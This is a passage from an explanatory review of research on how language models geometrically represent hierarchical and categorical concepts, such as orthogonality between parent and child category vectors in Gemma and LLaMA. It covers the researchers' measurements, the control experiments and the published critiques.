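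v = E[g(y) | member] − E[g(y) | non-member],

where every token in the vocabulary counts equally. An exact category vector in whitened coordinates is just the difference between two averages.

To find *animal* · *mammal*, one can now average the dot products of *animal* with the tokens. All mammals have b², with b now the length of *animal*. Among the non-mammals, a share s consists of other animals, which also have b², and the rest have zero. So

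*animal* · *mammal* = b² − sb², and *animal* · (*mammal* − *animal*) = −sb².

If 1% of the vocabulary names animals and 0.4% names mammals, s is 0.6%, and the angle between the parent and the difference is 90.3 degrees. The angle is slightly more than 90 degrees because whitening measures spread around the average token, whereas the theory puts the origin where the non-members are.

Exact vectors and whitening produce the right angle almost perfectly, which supports the theorem without relying on the informal step in its proof. However, the calculation uses only the fact that mammal tokens are a subset of animal tokens, so it would work for any set inside another, as long as exact vectors existed for both. This weakens the interpretation of the theorem and is relevant to the criticism in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data can give similar results.

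### How close a child lies to its parent

The angle between a parent and its child varies, and 45 degrees is only the value in the example. If *animal* is at right angles to *mammal* − *animal*, then *animal* · *mammal* equals the squared length of *animal*. Dividing by both lengths gives

cos(*animal*, *mammal*) = length of *animal* / length of *mammal*.

For categories that cover a small part of the vocabulary, the length is close to 1/√f, so the cosine is about the square root of the child's share of the parent's tokens. If 40% of animal tokens name mammals, the cosine of *animal* and *mammal* is 0.63. If 1% name dogs, the cosine of *animal* and *dog* is 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees. The *dog* vector would contain the entire *animal* vector plus a dog-specific part about ten times as long, but a researcher who measured the angle might conclude that the model represents dogs and animals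 as unrelated.

The same pattern appears when k exclusive subcategories together cover a parent category and their vectors are orthogonal with equal length L. The parent's vector must have the same dot product with each subcategory vector, so it is a multiple of their sum. That dot product must also equal the parent's squared length, which makes the parent's vector the average of the subcategory vectors. It has length L/√k, and its cosine with each subcategory vector is 1/√k. Subtracting the parent's vector from each subcategory vector gives k differences that sum to zero, and the cosine between any two of these differences is −1/(k − 1).

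| Number of subcategories | Cosine of parent and child | Angle | Cosine between two child-parent differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 60° | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 72° | −0.11 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84° | −0.01 |

Cosines also multiply down a chain. In the three-dimensional example, the cosine is 0.71 between *organism* and *animal* and between *animal* and *mammal*, so it is 0.50 between *organism* and *mammal*. Categories many levels apart should therefore look almost unrelated when compared by angle. A more reliable test of nesting is to subtract the ancestor's vector from the descendant's and check whether the remainder is at right angles to the ancestor's vector.

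### Whether siblings should be similar

Park and colleagues also make a prediction about siblings, categories with the same parent. Since *mammal* and *bird* both contain *animal*, they expect the cosine between the two to be substantial. This sounds plausible but does not follow from the theory's exact version. The dot product of two siblings has two parts:

*mammal* · *bird* = (length of *animal*)² + (*mammal* − *animal*) · (*bird* − *animal*).

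The shared part is positive, but the part from the differences can cancel it. In the example, the two parts are 1 and −1, so the siblings are at right angles.

The cancellation holds beyond this example. Birds and plants are both non-mammals, so making "mammal" more likely must not change the relative probabilities of "bird" and "plant". *Mammal* is therefore orthogonal to *bird* − *plant*, by the same reasoning that made *plant* orthogonal to *bird* − *mammal*. This means *mammal* has the same dot product with *bird*, *plant* and any other category that excludes mammals, including tools and minerals. From the averages in the previous calculation, this dot product is roughly −1 for small categories, which is negligible for vectors with lengths of 10 or more. In the exact theory, a mammal vector is no closer to a bird vector than to a mineral vector, and only categories that share tokens have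 vectors with a large cosine.

Clearly positive cosines between the vectors of sibling categories would therefore be a sign that the vectors are approximate. For instance, a real mammal vector might have a somewhat higher dot product with bird tokens than with mineral tokens, because birds and mammals occur in similar texts. That similarity would be meaningful, but it is an error under the definition.

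Measurements in hidden layers show such similarity. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child, nearly zero between the parent and the child-parent difference, and about −0.30 between the differences of two siblings. No row of the table fits all three averages. A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to about two orthogonal subcategories, and −0.30 to between four and five. If siblings had equal lengths, the averages would imply a cosine of roughly 0.37 between them. These results don't refute the theory, because Shang and colleagues represent each concept by the average of its members and the theorem doesn't cover hidden layers. But they are a reason to treat the claim that the parent is orthogonal to the difference separately from the claim that siblings are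 orthogonal to each other.

### Categories with more than two values

For a categorical concept, such as the class of an animal, Park and colleagues form the convex hull of the vectors for all its values. This is the set of all weighted averages of the vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and it is a polytope. The vectors for *mammal* and *bird* give a line segment, adding *fish* gives a triangle, and adding *reptile* can give a tetrahedron.

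If four classes are at the corners of a tetrahedron, an edge connects each pair and no class lies between two others, so the classes don't have to be in any order.

A simplex is a polytope whose k corners span k − 1 dimensions. A polytope with four corners is therefore a simplex if it is a tetrahedron, but not if its corners lie in a plane. Park and colleagues prove that the values form a simplex if they are mutually exclusive and if, for any chosen probabilities over them, some context vector makes the model produce exactly those probabilities. The second condition can hold only for positive probabilities, because softmax never assigns a probability of zero.

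The proof starts with three values, such as *mammal*, *bird* and *fish*. If their vectors lay on one line, no push along that line could raise P(fish) without changing the odds of mammal versus bird, so the model could not set the three probabilities freely. If the vectors form a triangle, a push towards the fish corner and perpendicular to the opposite side raises P(fish) and leaves those odds unchanged. The proof extends to more values by adding them one at a time.

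The condition is meant to separate natural concepts from arbitrary lists such as {dog, sandwich, running}, for which the definition also gives a polytope. With exact category vectors, however, the condition is unnecessary. Suppose the vector for *fish* were a weighted sum of the vectors for *mammal* and *bird*. Those two vectors have dot product zero with every fish token, so their weighted sum would too. But the *fish* vector must have a positive dot product with fish tokens. So when categories are exclusive, none of their vectors can be a weighted sum of the others, which makes the polytope a simplex. The same reasoning applies to dogs, sandwiches and running, so in the exact theory a simplex is not evidence that a category is natural.

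It also limits how many exclusive categories can all have exact vectors. Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions have room for about 2,048 of them. The model has far more tokens than that, so most single words cannot have exact vectors of their own. The theory must therefore become approximate at some level between broad categories and individual words.

The simplex result is less prominent in the ICLR version of the paper than in the 2024 preprint. In the preprint, it was a theorem in the main text, and the abstract described complex concepts as built from "direct sums of simplices". The ICLR version keeps the statement and proof as a proposition in an appendix, and its main text refers to direct sums of polytopes.

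### How the levels fit together

In a direct sum of subspaces, every vector splits in exactly one way into a part from each subspace. Here each set of sibling categories has a subspace containing the contrasts between them. Plant and animal need one dimension. Mammal, bird, fish and reptile need three, and dog, tiger and elephant need two. These subspaces are at right angles to each other because of the orthogonality relations, so together they take up six dimensions.

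The vector of a narrow category can then be written as the broadest one plus a series of differences:

*dog* = *organism* + (*animal* − *organism*) + (*mammal* − *animal*) + (*dog* − *mammal*).

The parts are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add to the squared length of *dog*. In the three-dimensional example, which stops at mammals, the parts have squared lengths ½, ½ and 1, so *mammal* has squared length 2. A researcher can change one level at a time by adding the corresponding difference, although, as noted earlier, changing the choice among animals generally changes P(animal) too.

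The reasoning about non-members also applies to contrasts in separate branches, such as dog versus cat and robin versus eagle, which the four relations do not cover. A push towards dogs must not change the choice between robin and eagle, because neither is a dog. A push towards cats must not change it either, so *dog* − *cat* is at right angles to *eagle* − *robin*.

The combined space also contains points that correspond to no category, such as *plant* + (*mammal* − *animal*). Adding this vector to the model's representation would make plants more likely and also favor mammals over other animals, but no plant is a mammal. The direct sum describes how the directions fit together without interfering, but not which combinations of values exist.

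The geometry also doesn't require a perfect tree. WordNet gives some categories more than one parent, and for those Park and colleagues use one of the parents to compute the child-parent difference. The theorem would apply to each parent separately, since the proof requires only that one set of tokens contain another. The hierarchical relations don't apply to categories that cut across each other, such as mammals and things that live in water. If every combination of their values is possible, the original rule for causally separable concepts applies.

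### What the theory does not claim

All these results assume that exact vectors exist for the categories in question. Park and colleagues state that they want to understand the structure of linear representations "if they do exist", rather than to show why they should. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) describes the framework as postulating the ideal vectors and treating measured departures from right angles as noise. The theorem derives right angles from exact vectors and a causal inner product, but finding right angles between estimated vectors does not establish that exact ones exist.

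The theory also takes the membership of each category as given. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Bo Xiong objects that a list of tokens leaves out the attributes that make something a bird, such as having feathers and laying eggs. He proposes representing a category as the region where several attributes each exceed a threshold, an intersection of half-spaces. Combining two categories then means imposing both sets of attributes. The token sets do omit these attributes, but the two proposals are less opposed than his objection suggests. An exact animal vector also separates members from non-members by a threshold, which can be anywhere between 0 and b², and Xiong's attributes are themselves directions. His proposal explains a category through its attributes but doesn't explain how the model represents an attribute such as "has feathers".

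The theorem applies only to the last layer. Earlier layers have no token vectors of their own to compute the whitening from, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers as an open question.

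## Measurements on the output vocabularies of Gemma and LLaMA

The theory makes predictions about a model's stored token vectors, so researchers can test it without running the model on text. Park and colleagues did this for Gemma-2B and, in the ICLR version of their paper, for LLaMA-3-8B. They needed a list of member tokens for each category, a way to estimate the category's vector from that list, and other tokens to check the estimate.

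### Turning WordNet into word lists

The word set for each synset contained the words that WordNet lists under it, plurals of the nouns, several tenses of each verb, and both capitalised and lower-case spellings. It included only tokens that begin with a space, because a model outputs these when it starts a new word. Requiring each synset to have at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. Any synset with only one child was merged with that child.

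The threshold favors broad categories with many common words. The part of the tree under "animal" has only 15 categories, which include bird, reptile, carnivore and odd-toed ungulate but not dog. Because "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" count as four words, a category can reach 50 words with far fewer nouns. If every noun had four forms in the vocabulary, 13 nouns would be enough.

### Fitting a category vector

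To find a direction with which a category's members have large and nearly equal dot products, Park and colleagues use a variant of linear discriminant analysis. Let m be the average of the members' whitened vectors and C their covariance matrix. For a direction u of length one, the members' projections have mean u·m and variance uᵀCu. The estimator looks for the u that maximises

(u·m)² / uᵀCu, and the solution is proportional to C⁻¹m.

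The usual discriminant also accounts for the spread of the non-members. That would make little difference here, because the whitened vocabulary has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and nearly all of it lies outside any small category.

Suppose the members' first coordinate has mean 2 and variance 4, their second has mean 1 and variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The ratio is 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. Along the mean vector, (2, 1), it is only about 1.5, because that vector gives more weight to the first coordinate, where the members vary more. The discriminant divides each mean by its variance, which gives the direction (0.5, 4) and a ratio of 5. The members' average projection is smaller along this direction than along the mean vector, but their projections vary much less.

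To set the length, they project the average member onto this direction:

category vector = (u·m) u.

In the example, the discriminant vector has length 1.24 and the mean vector m has length 2.24. The discriminant vector is a projection of m, so it can never be longer than m.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. A category with 50 words may have only 35 for fitting, and 35 points in 2,048 dimensions vary in at most 34 directions. In the other 2,014, their estimated variance is zero, so C has no inverse. A naive estimator could also pick a direction in which the training words agree perfectly by accident. Park and colleagues therefore use the Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage estimator, which replaces C by

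(1 − δ) C + δ σ² I,

where σ² is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix, and the data determine δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ were 1, every direction would have the same variance and the estimator would return the mean vector. The fitted vectors do turn out to be similar to the mean vectors. Park and colleagues still prefer the discriminant, because both the training and the test words scattered more widely around the predicted value when they used the mean.

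### Held-out words

The ICLR version fitted each vector to 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%, while the 2024 preprint used an 80/20 split. A word's score is its dot product with the category vector, divided by that vector's squared length. The score should be 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words.

Two of the results follow from the method. Training words average exactly 1 in any category, even an arbitrary one, because the vector's length is set to produce that average. Random words average about 0 for any vector because whitening centers the vocabulary. The evidence comes from the test words, which averaged near 1 for most noun synsets but near 0 when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the tokens. They show this in a plot and don't state how many synsets fell short or by how much.

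The spread of the scores matters as much as their average, but the error bars in the two versions of Park and colleagues' paper are easy to misread because they represent different things. In the preprint, they show 1.96 standard errors, which measure how precisely the average is estimated. Such a bar extends about 0.6 standard deviations on each side for a category with 10 test words, but only 0.06 for one with 1,000, even if the scores vary just as much. In the ICLR version, the bars show standard deviations, which measure the spread.

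The test is also easier than it looks. Park and colleagues describe splitting words, including plurals and capitalised forms, into training and test sets. If the split was random, a test word with three other forms in the vocabulary had a 97% chance of having at least one of them in the training set. "Dogs" is not a very independent test of a vector fitted to "dog" and "Dog". The shuffled control doesn't rule out that similarity between forms of the same noun explains the result, because shuffling breaks that similarity too. Keeping all forms of a noun on the same side of the split would be a stricter test.

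### What a push does to subcategories

Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a vector would change the odds between pairs of tokens. They took the vector for a contrast between two parent categories, such as plant versus animal, scaled it to length one, and computed how much adding it would change the logit difference for every pair. This change is the dot product of the vector with the difference between the two token vectors, so it is the same in every context.

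The table gives their means and standard deviations. The last column, calculated from these, shows how much a push that quadruples the parent odds would change the odds of a child pair, taking one standard deviation as typical.

| Parent contrast | Change in parent pairs | Child contrast | Change in child pairs | Typical disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plant versus animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal versus reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 | 39% |
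| fluid versus solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal versus food | 0.38 ± 1.54 | 24% |
| scientist versus contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete versus player | −0.15 ± 1.14 | 12% |

The child contrasts hardly move on average, as the theory predicts, but individual pairs do. After whitening, the projections of two random tokens onto a unit vector differ with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the child pairs scatter almost as widely as pairs of arbitrary words. The vectors work because they separate the parent categories by a large distance, not because projections within a category are unusually similar. For plant versus animal, the distance is modest enough that the odds of a mammal relative to a reptile can easily rise or fall by a third.

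These numbers are probably better than they would be for words not used in the fitting, because Park and colleagues fitted the vectors to all the words, including those in the table. With 2,048 dimensions, a discriminant can separate a small set of words from the rest of the vocabulary even if the words in the set have little in common. That may contribute to the large value for scientists and contestants, although the theory also predicts longer vectors for smaller categories.

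### The tree in the angles

To see whether the vectors reproduce the whole hierarchy, Park and colleagues made two heatmaps with a row and a column for every noun synset. One shows how many steps separate each pair of synsets in WordNet, and the other shows the cosine between their category vectors. The same blocks appear in both. The cosine is high between parents and children, and between siblings such as bird and mammal. Park and colleagues compared the heatmaps visually, without a correlation coefficient.

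In the exact theory, siblings are no more alike than unrelated categories, so the sibling cosines show that Gemma's vectors fit the theory only approximately, although Park and colleagues count these cosines as a successful prediction. Most of the similarity must come from the token vectors themselves, because the siblings' word lists share few or no words.

They then measured the cosine between each parent vector and the child-parent difference. It was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, whether they used all the words or a separate random 70% of the words for each synset. Successive differences down a chain, such as *animal* − *organism* and *mammal* − *animal*, were also nearly at right angles. Judging how much of this reflects meaning requires the controls with random parents and shuffled vectors.

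When Park and colleagues centered Gemma's token vectors but did not whiten them, the cosines between parents and child-parent differences were no longer close to zero. Researchers who compare categories in the model's original coordinates therefore shouldn't expect right angles.

### Pictures of animals

WordNet's divisions of the animal kingdom are awkward to illustrate because they include "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate" where most people would expect "fish" or "insect". Park and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to generate lists of plants and of six classes of animal for their plots, then checked the lists by hand. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which tests the same plots on unrelated words, quotes some of the entries, including "beaver", "panther" and "colobus" for mammals and "wigeon" and "parrot" for birds.

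The two-dimensional plots show all 256,000 tokens projected onto planes such as the one through *animal* and *mammal*. Most tokens form a gray cloud around the origin. Animal words lie at a roughly constant distance along *animal*, and mammals are also shifted at right angles to it. A three-dimensional plot shows mammals, birds and fish at the corners of a triangle, with *animal* perpendicular to the triangle's plane. Another adds reptiles, and the four groups form a tetrahedron.

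The shapes are weak evidence, because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle. The clustering of words near the corners is more informative, but some of it would occur for any lists of words, because here too the vectors were fitted to the same words that appear in the plots.

### Verbs and LLaMA-3

The verb hierarchy gave similar results, but not all of its 364 synsets could be used to test nesting. The plot of child-parent differences covers only about 200 of them and the plot of successive differences about 100, evidently because many verb categories have no parent or grandparent in the sample.

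Park and colleagues repeated the noun measurements on LLaMA-3-8B and describe the findings as largely analogous. Held-out words had scores near 1 for most categories, the heatmap showed the WordNet tree, and both kinds of right angle appeared. The plots include a little over 400 noun categories, versus 593 for Gemma, probably because LLaMA-3's vocabulary is about half as large, so fewer synsets reach 50 words. Park and colleagues don't report results for verbs or changes in logits for this model. The replication makes it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to Gemma, but it uses the same word lists and estimator, so any flaw in those would affect the results for both models.

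### Language families

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test of the theory because its hierarchy doesn't come from WordNet. It applies the theory to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and LLaMA-3-8B. Each family corresponds to a parent category like "animal", and its languages correspond to subcategories like "mammal" and "bird".

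The eight languages form 28 pairs. Translations for each language pair came from a bilingual dictionary or Google Translate, and the differences between token vectors were averaged over the words that were single tokens. In Qwen3-4B, each word pair was compared with a direction estimated from the other word pairs. Word pairs for English–French and German–English aligned with this direction much better than random pairs did, but the result for Dutch–Swedish was weaker. After whitening, the directions for two language pairs with no language in common were mostly nearly orthogonal. The exceptions mostly involved related languages. Directions involving German also overlapped with the direction for capital letters, as expected, since German capitalises its nouns.

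To test for a hierarchy, Marinov and colleagues plotted the words of each family in whitened coordinates. In all three models, the four languages formed a rough tetrahedron approximately at right angles to the family's direction. This matches the prediction that a parent is orthogonal to the contrasts between its children. They also report that languages with similar vocabulary or spelling lie closer together within the tetrahedron.

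The exact theory does not account for such graded distances. In it, the vectors of exclusive categories are nearly orthogonal and their lengths are set by the number of tokens, so the distance between two corners depends only on the sizes of the two categories. If two languages are closer together than their sizes imply, their vectors must encode a similarity that the theory leaves out, as the vectors for mammals and birds did.

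Shared spelling may explain part of it. "Hand" is a word in English, Dutch and Swedish, and a language model stores one vector for the token whichever language the text is in. Categories that share tokens should have similar vectors even in the exact theory, so languages that share more words would have closer vectors. Separating this effect from a more general similarity would require removing the shared words.

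Marinov and colleagues support the tetrahedron and the graded distances with plots, but don't report measured angles or distances. They also don't plot a mixed group, such as Swedish, German, Spanish and Italian, to show whether four languages need to be related to form a tetrahedron perpendicular to their common direction. The study extends the theory to a new kind of category but doesn't test it very severely, because it covers only two language families, both written in the Latin alphabet.

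### Words the vocabulary leaves out

All these measurements cover only words that a model stores as single tokens. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) found in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* that, for most models, such words make up less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual version of WordNet. The share is much higher for common English nouns. Frequent words are more likely to have their own token, so the vector for "bird" depends more on "eagle" and "duck" than on the names of obscure species.

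A single token can also be part of an unrelated word. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", so when the model outputs "ad", it may be starting a word that has nothing to do with advertising. Marinov and colleagues mention the same problem with "bas" and "est", which are French words but also pieces of other words. Filtering out multi-token words doesn't remove these cases.

Valois and colleagues propose representing a word of several tokens as an ordered list of its token vectors, and a concept as the list that best fits its words. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3, words had positive projections onto their own concepts, while random lists had projections near zero. They didn't test for right angles between nested categories. The theory also doesn't carry over directly to words of several tokens, because a model outputs a two-token word in two steps and the context vector changes in between.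 As a result, no single change to the context vector multiplies the probability of the whole word by a fixed factor.

### Ambiguous words and the choice of lists

Park and colleagues assign a word to every category in which any of its senses appears, so "seal" counts fully as an animal word even though it can also mean a stamp in wax or a strip that keeps water out. This problem affects even familiar examples like "dog". WordNet lists it as an animal, an informal word for a man, a sausage and a mechanical catch, so it counts as a member of animals, people, foods and devices.

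An average score of 1 does not rule out such cases. Suppose a fifth of the words on a list almost always have some other meaning and score 0. Since the average member determines the length, the remaining words would average 1.25, and the average for the whole list would still be 1. The split would show up only in the standard deviation, which would be at least 0.5.

The lists also limit what the results can establish about a model's own categories. If a WordNet category does badly, the model may lack a vector for it, or few writers may use that category. A category that does well can be recovered from the token vectors, but the model may still organise its vocabulary mainly by categories outside the test, such as pets or seafood. Park and colleagues have two lists for "animal", one from WordNet and one from ChatGPT-4, but they don't report the angle between the two resulting vectors, which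 would indicate how much a category vector depends on the source of the list.

### Typical and doubtful members

*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) describes typicality, people's tendency to see some members of a category as more representative than others, as one of the most robust findings about human categories. For example, English speakers consider robins and crows more typical birds than penguins and ostriches. The theory allows for this, because all four can have equal dot products with *bird* without being equally typical.

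Doubtful membership is harder to represent with a word list, which must either include a word or leave it out. In 1978, the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people how sure they were that an item belonged to a category, and found that membership itself comes in degrees. For example, people accept a dress as clothing more readily than a plaster.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models, including versions of Gemma and LLaMA, with human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They grouped the items automatically by their vectors and measured agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Groupings based on the vectors that models store for their input tokens scored about 0.45 on average. But similarity within the categories correlated only weakly with typicality, below 0.2 for most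 models.

These results fit the idea that token vectors encode membership more clearly than typicality. They don't test the theory directly, because Shani and colleagues used input vectors and did not project them onto category vectors. The use of input vectors matters less for Gemma, whose input and output vectors are the same apart from scaling. The correlations could also be weaker because a single vector can mix several senses of a word. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) found that separating a word's senses brought the typicality predictions of BERT, an older language model, closer to human rankings. But Shani and colleagues report that ambiguous words are rare in their data and can't explain their findings.

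Park and colleagues expect the scores of members to scatter evenly around 1, as random error would. Comparing each bird's score on *bird* with human ratings of how typical that bird is would test this. If robins consistently scored higher than penguins, at least part of the scatter would reflect graded membership, and pushing the model towards "bird" would favor robins over penguins.

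## Control experiments with random and opposite categories

The measurements on Gemma and LLaMA are evidence about meaning only if meaningless categories give different results. Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Nandi Schoots tested this by running Park and colleagues' code, with its original settings, on lists of emotions and of unrelated objects. They published the results in two forum posts in 2024 and on the blog track of ICLR 2025. They call Park and colleagues' results on right angles and polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" in the abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They claimed on their conference poster to undermine Park and colleagues' conclusions, because random data give similar results.

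### Nonsense, emotions and an untrained matrix

For the nonsense experiment, Golechha and colleagues used five lists of roughly 100 unrelated objects each. One began with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine, and another with ocean, microscope, tiger, pasta and umbrella. They treated each list as a subcategory, like "mammal", and the five lists combined as the parent category, like "animal". The plots showed the same right angles as the animal plots, and the lists formed a simplex, as the classes of animal had.

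For the emotion experiment, Golechha and colleagues asked ChatGPT for words for six emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. They plotted the words in the plane spanned by the vectors for *sadness* and for all emotions. They expected joy words such as "mirth" and "bliss" to have negative values on the sadness axis, since joy is the opposite of sadness, but these words clustered around zero.

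They also replaced Gemma's token vectors with random ones, like those in an untrained model, and fitted the animal categories again. The right angles and polytopes still appeared, even though the random vectors for "dog" and "cat" were no more related than those for any other two words.

ChatGPT generates each word based on the previous ones, so its lists may not be very random. One reader therefore drew lists of tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These lists also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the center than those of the animal categories, and the two-dimensional plot was less clear.

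A reader of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objected that the result shown in the plots follows partly from how they were constructed. Mammal words are also on the animal list, so they help determine both vectors and should lie far out along both. The code also appears to draw the vertical axis along the part of *mammal* perpendicular to *animal*, rather than along *mammal* itself, so the axes of that plot are at right angles for any two categories.

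### Why unrelated words form a cluster

A random set of tokens can look like a category because each token contributes to the set's mean vector and so points slightly towards it. After whitening, the squared length of Gemma-2B's token vectors averages 2,048, the number of dimensions. If n tokens have nothing in common, their vectors are nearly orthogonal and their mean has a squared length of about 2,048/n. Along the mean's direction, the n tokens average √(2,048/n) and all other tokens average about zero, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups.

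For 100 tokens, the average is 4.5, which is far enough from the rest of the vocabulary to look like a category, even though the words have nothing in common except being on the same list. A word that wasn't on the list would be near zero.

The reader's weaker picture fits this calculation. The vector for real animals contains this accidental part plus whatever animal words share, so it should be longer than the vector for random tokens. If each of the reader's lists had 100 tokens, the parent list combining all four would have 400, and its words would lie at only 2.3, where they would partly merge with the rest of the vocabulary.

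The same arithmetic provides a control for the pushes between parent categories. Two lists of 50 random tokens, the smallest size Park and colleagues allowed, would be about 9.0 apart along the line between their means, and longer lists would be closer together. The measured change for scientist versus contestant, 14.4, is well above what random lists would give, unless those words have unusually long vectors. But two random lists of about 156 tokens would match the 5.1 measured for plant versus animal, so that change is evidence of shared meaning only if the plant and animal lists are longer than that.

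### With at least as many dimensions as tokens

Golechha and colleagues also argue mathematically that the right angles are to be expected. They begin with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens, in which whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. Their example has six tokens in two invented categories, "bleggs" (a, b and c) and "rubes" (d, e and f). The bleggs divide further into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c).

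If the token vectors have length one and serve as the axes, the category vectors are

The four vectors are *blegg* = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), *rube* = (0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), *lant* = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and *nant* = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The relations from the theorem then hold exactly:

- *blegg* · (*lant* − *blegg*) = ⅓ − ⅓ = 0
- *blegg* · (*lant* − *nant*) = ⅓ − ⅓ = 0
- (*blegg* − *rube*) · (*lant* − *nant*) = ⅓ − ⅓ = 0

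Any other way of sorting the six letters would work equally well, and so would any other invertible matrix of token vectors.

The post mistakenly defines *blegg* as the sum of a, b and c, which makes the first dot product −2. It should be their average, because the theory requires a category vector's dot product with each member to equal the category vector's squared length. The argument still holds with this correction. It also holds after centering, which gives six orthogonal vectors cosines of −0.2 with each other. The centered vectors span only five dimensions, so adding a suitable constant vector along the sixth makes them orthogonal again without changing any probability.

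The example is consistent with the theorem. Adding *blegg* to a context vector multiplies the probabilities of a, b and c by the same factor relative to the other tokens, as the definition requires. In a model with this many dimensions, every set of tokens has an exact category vector, and the right angles follow whether or not the set is meaningful.

Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so an arbitrary set of its tokens generally has no exact vector. The animal words may therefore lack even an approximate one. The right angles found for these words don't show that one exists if nonsense lists produce right angles too.

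### With fewer dimensions than tokens

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.022 for d = 2,048. Golechha and colleagues conclude from this that made-up hierarchies in models like Gemma should obey the theorem up to errors of about this size, so cosines of this size are not evidence of anything.

Whitening strengthens the effect. If the original token vectors varied mainly along 100 directions, two random tokens would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 or −0.1. Whitening spreads the variation evenly over all 2,048 dimensions, which reduces the typical size of the cosine to 0.022. The definition of a causal inner product allows this, because it requires causally separable concepts to be orthogonal but doesn't prevent other concepts from being orthogonal too.

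This argument has a gap, though. A random parent vector and a random child vector are nearly orthogonal, but the theorem concerns the parent vector and the difference vector, child minus parent. If the parent and child vectors have the same length, the cosine between the parent and the difference is −0.71. The blegg example avoids this because *blegg* is the average of its subcategories. High dimensionality produces the right angle only when the word lists also overlap.

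The argument about polytopes does not have this gap. Four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in a plane, so they form a tetrahedron. Golechha and colleagues add that another random vector would almost never fall inside the polytope unless the number of categories were astronomically large. We should therefore expect any small set of categories to form a simplex.

### Should joy be the opposite of sadness?

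Golechha and colleagues see the position of the joy words as a sign of a problem with whitening. They argue that if opposites look orthogonal, a direction no longer corresponds to a concept in the usual sense, and a model can't be steered both ways along it.

However, the theory predicts the result they found odd. *Sadness* represents a yes-or-no feature, sadness versus everything else, so "bliss" and "table" are both on the negative side. If joy words had negative dot products with *sadness* and "table" had zero, pushing the model towards sadness would change the odds of "bliss" versus "table", which the definition forbids. The contrast between joy and sadness has a different vector, *joy* − *sadness*, and the two groups of words do have dot products of opposite signs with that vector.

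The contrast *joy* − *sadness* can steer a model toward either emotion. Suppose the only possible words are "bliss", "grief" and "table", all equally likely. Moving against *sadness* until the weight of "grief" falls to a quarter of its original value raises the probabilities of both "bliss" and "table" from 0.33 to 0.44. Moving along *joy* − *sadness* until the weight of "grief" falls to a quarter and that of "bliss" quadruples raises the probability of "bliss" to 0.76. The critics' complaint therefore applies to using *sadness* alone and expecting its reverse to be joy.

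In correspondence with the critics, Park and colleagues gave another reason not to expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Some contexts make both opposites more likely. For example, "joy" and "grief" are both good continuations of "She was overcome with". The critics were still concerned about the consequences for steering.

Kiho Park, the first author of the original paper, also pointed out in a public reply that the plot contained no joy vector. According to the caption, *sadness* was orthogonal to *sadness* − *joy*, but the plane was built from *sadness* and the vector for all emotions. Park estimated the *sadness* and *joy* vectors from the critics' lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them, and of 0.68 between *sadness* and *sadness* − *joy*. The vectors named in the caption are therefore not orthogonal, and the theory doesn't predict that they would be, because neither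 *sadness* nor *joy* contains the other.

A cosine of 0.22 is ten times the typical value for random vectors, so joy and sadness are somewhat alike in Gemma rather than opposite or unrelated. Words that appear in both lists could account for part of this similarity. If two lists of equal length share 22% of their entries and the words are otherwise unrelated, their mean vectors have a cosine of 0.22. The critics' lists for anger and disgust do share words, including "displeasure" and "disdain". Removing any words shared by the joy and sadness lists would show how much similarity remains.

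### Park's reply and the new baselines

Park agreed that the original experiments did not have enough baselines. The second version of the preprint added two, and both remain in the ICLR version.

One control experiment replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-parent difference is then far from zero. Park concluded from this that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the right angles found with the real parents.

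The other control shuffles the vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "Tuesday". This destroys the relations between words but preserves the length of every list and the overlaps between them. In effect, it invents nested categories, such as a child {dog, sandwich, running} whose parent also includes France, scientist and diamond. With all words in the fit, the shuffled vectors also gave right angles. Park acknowledged this, but replied that although one can define a hierarchy by inclusion, the paper is about hierarchies of meaning. An appendix to the paper explains the result for shuffled vectors with a short proof.

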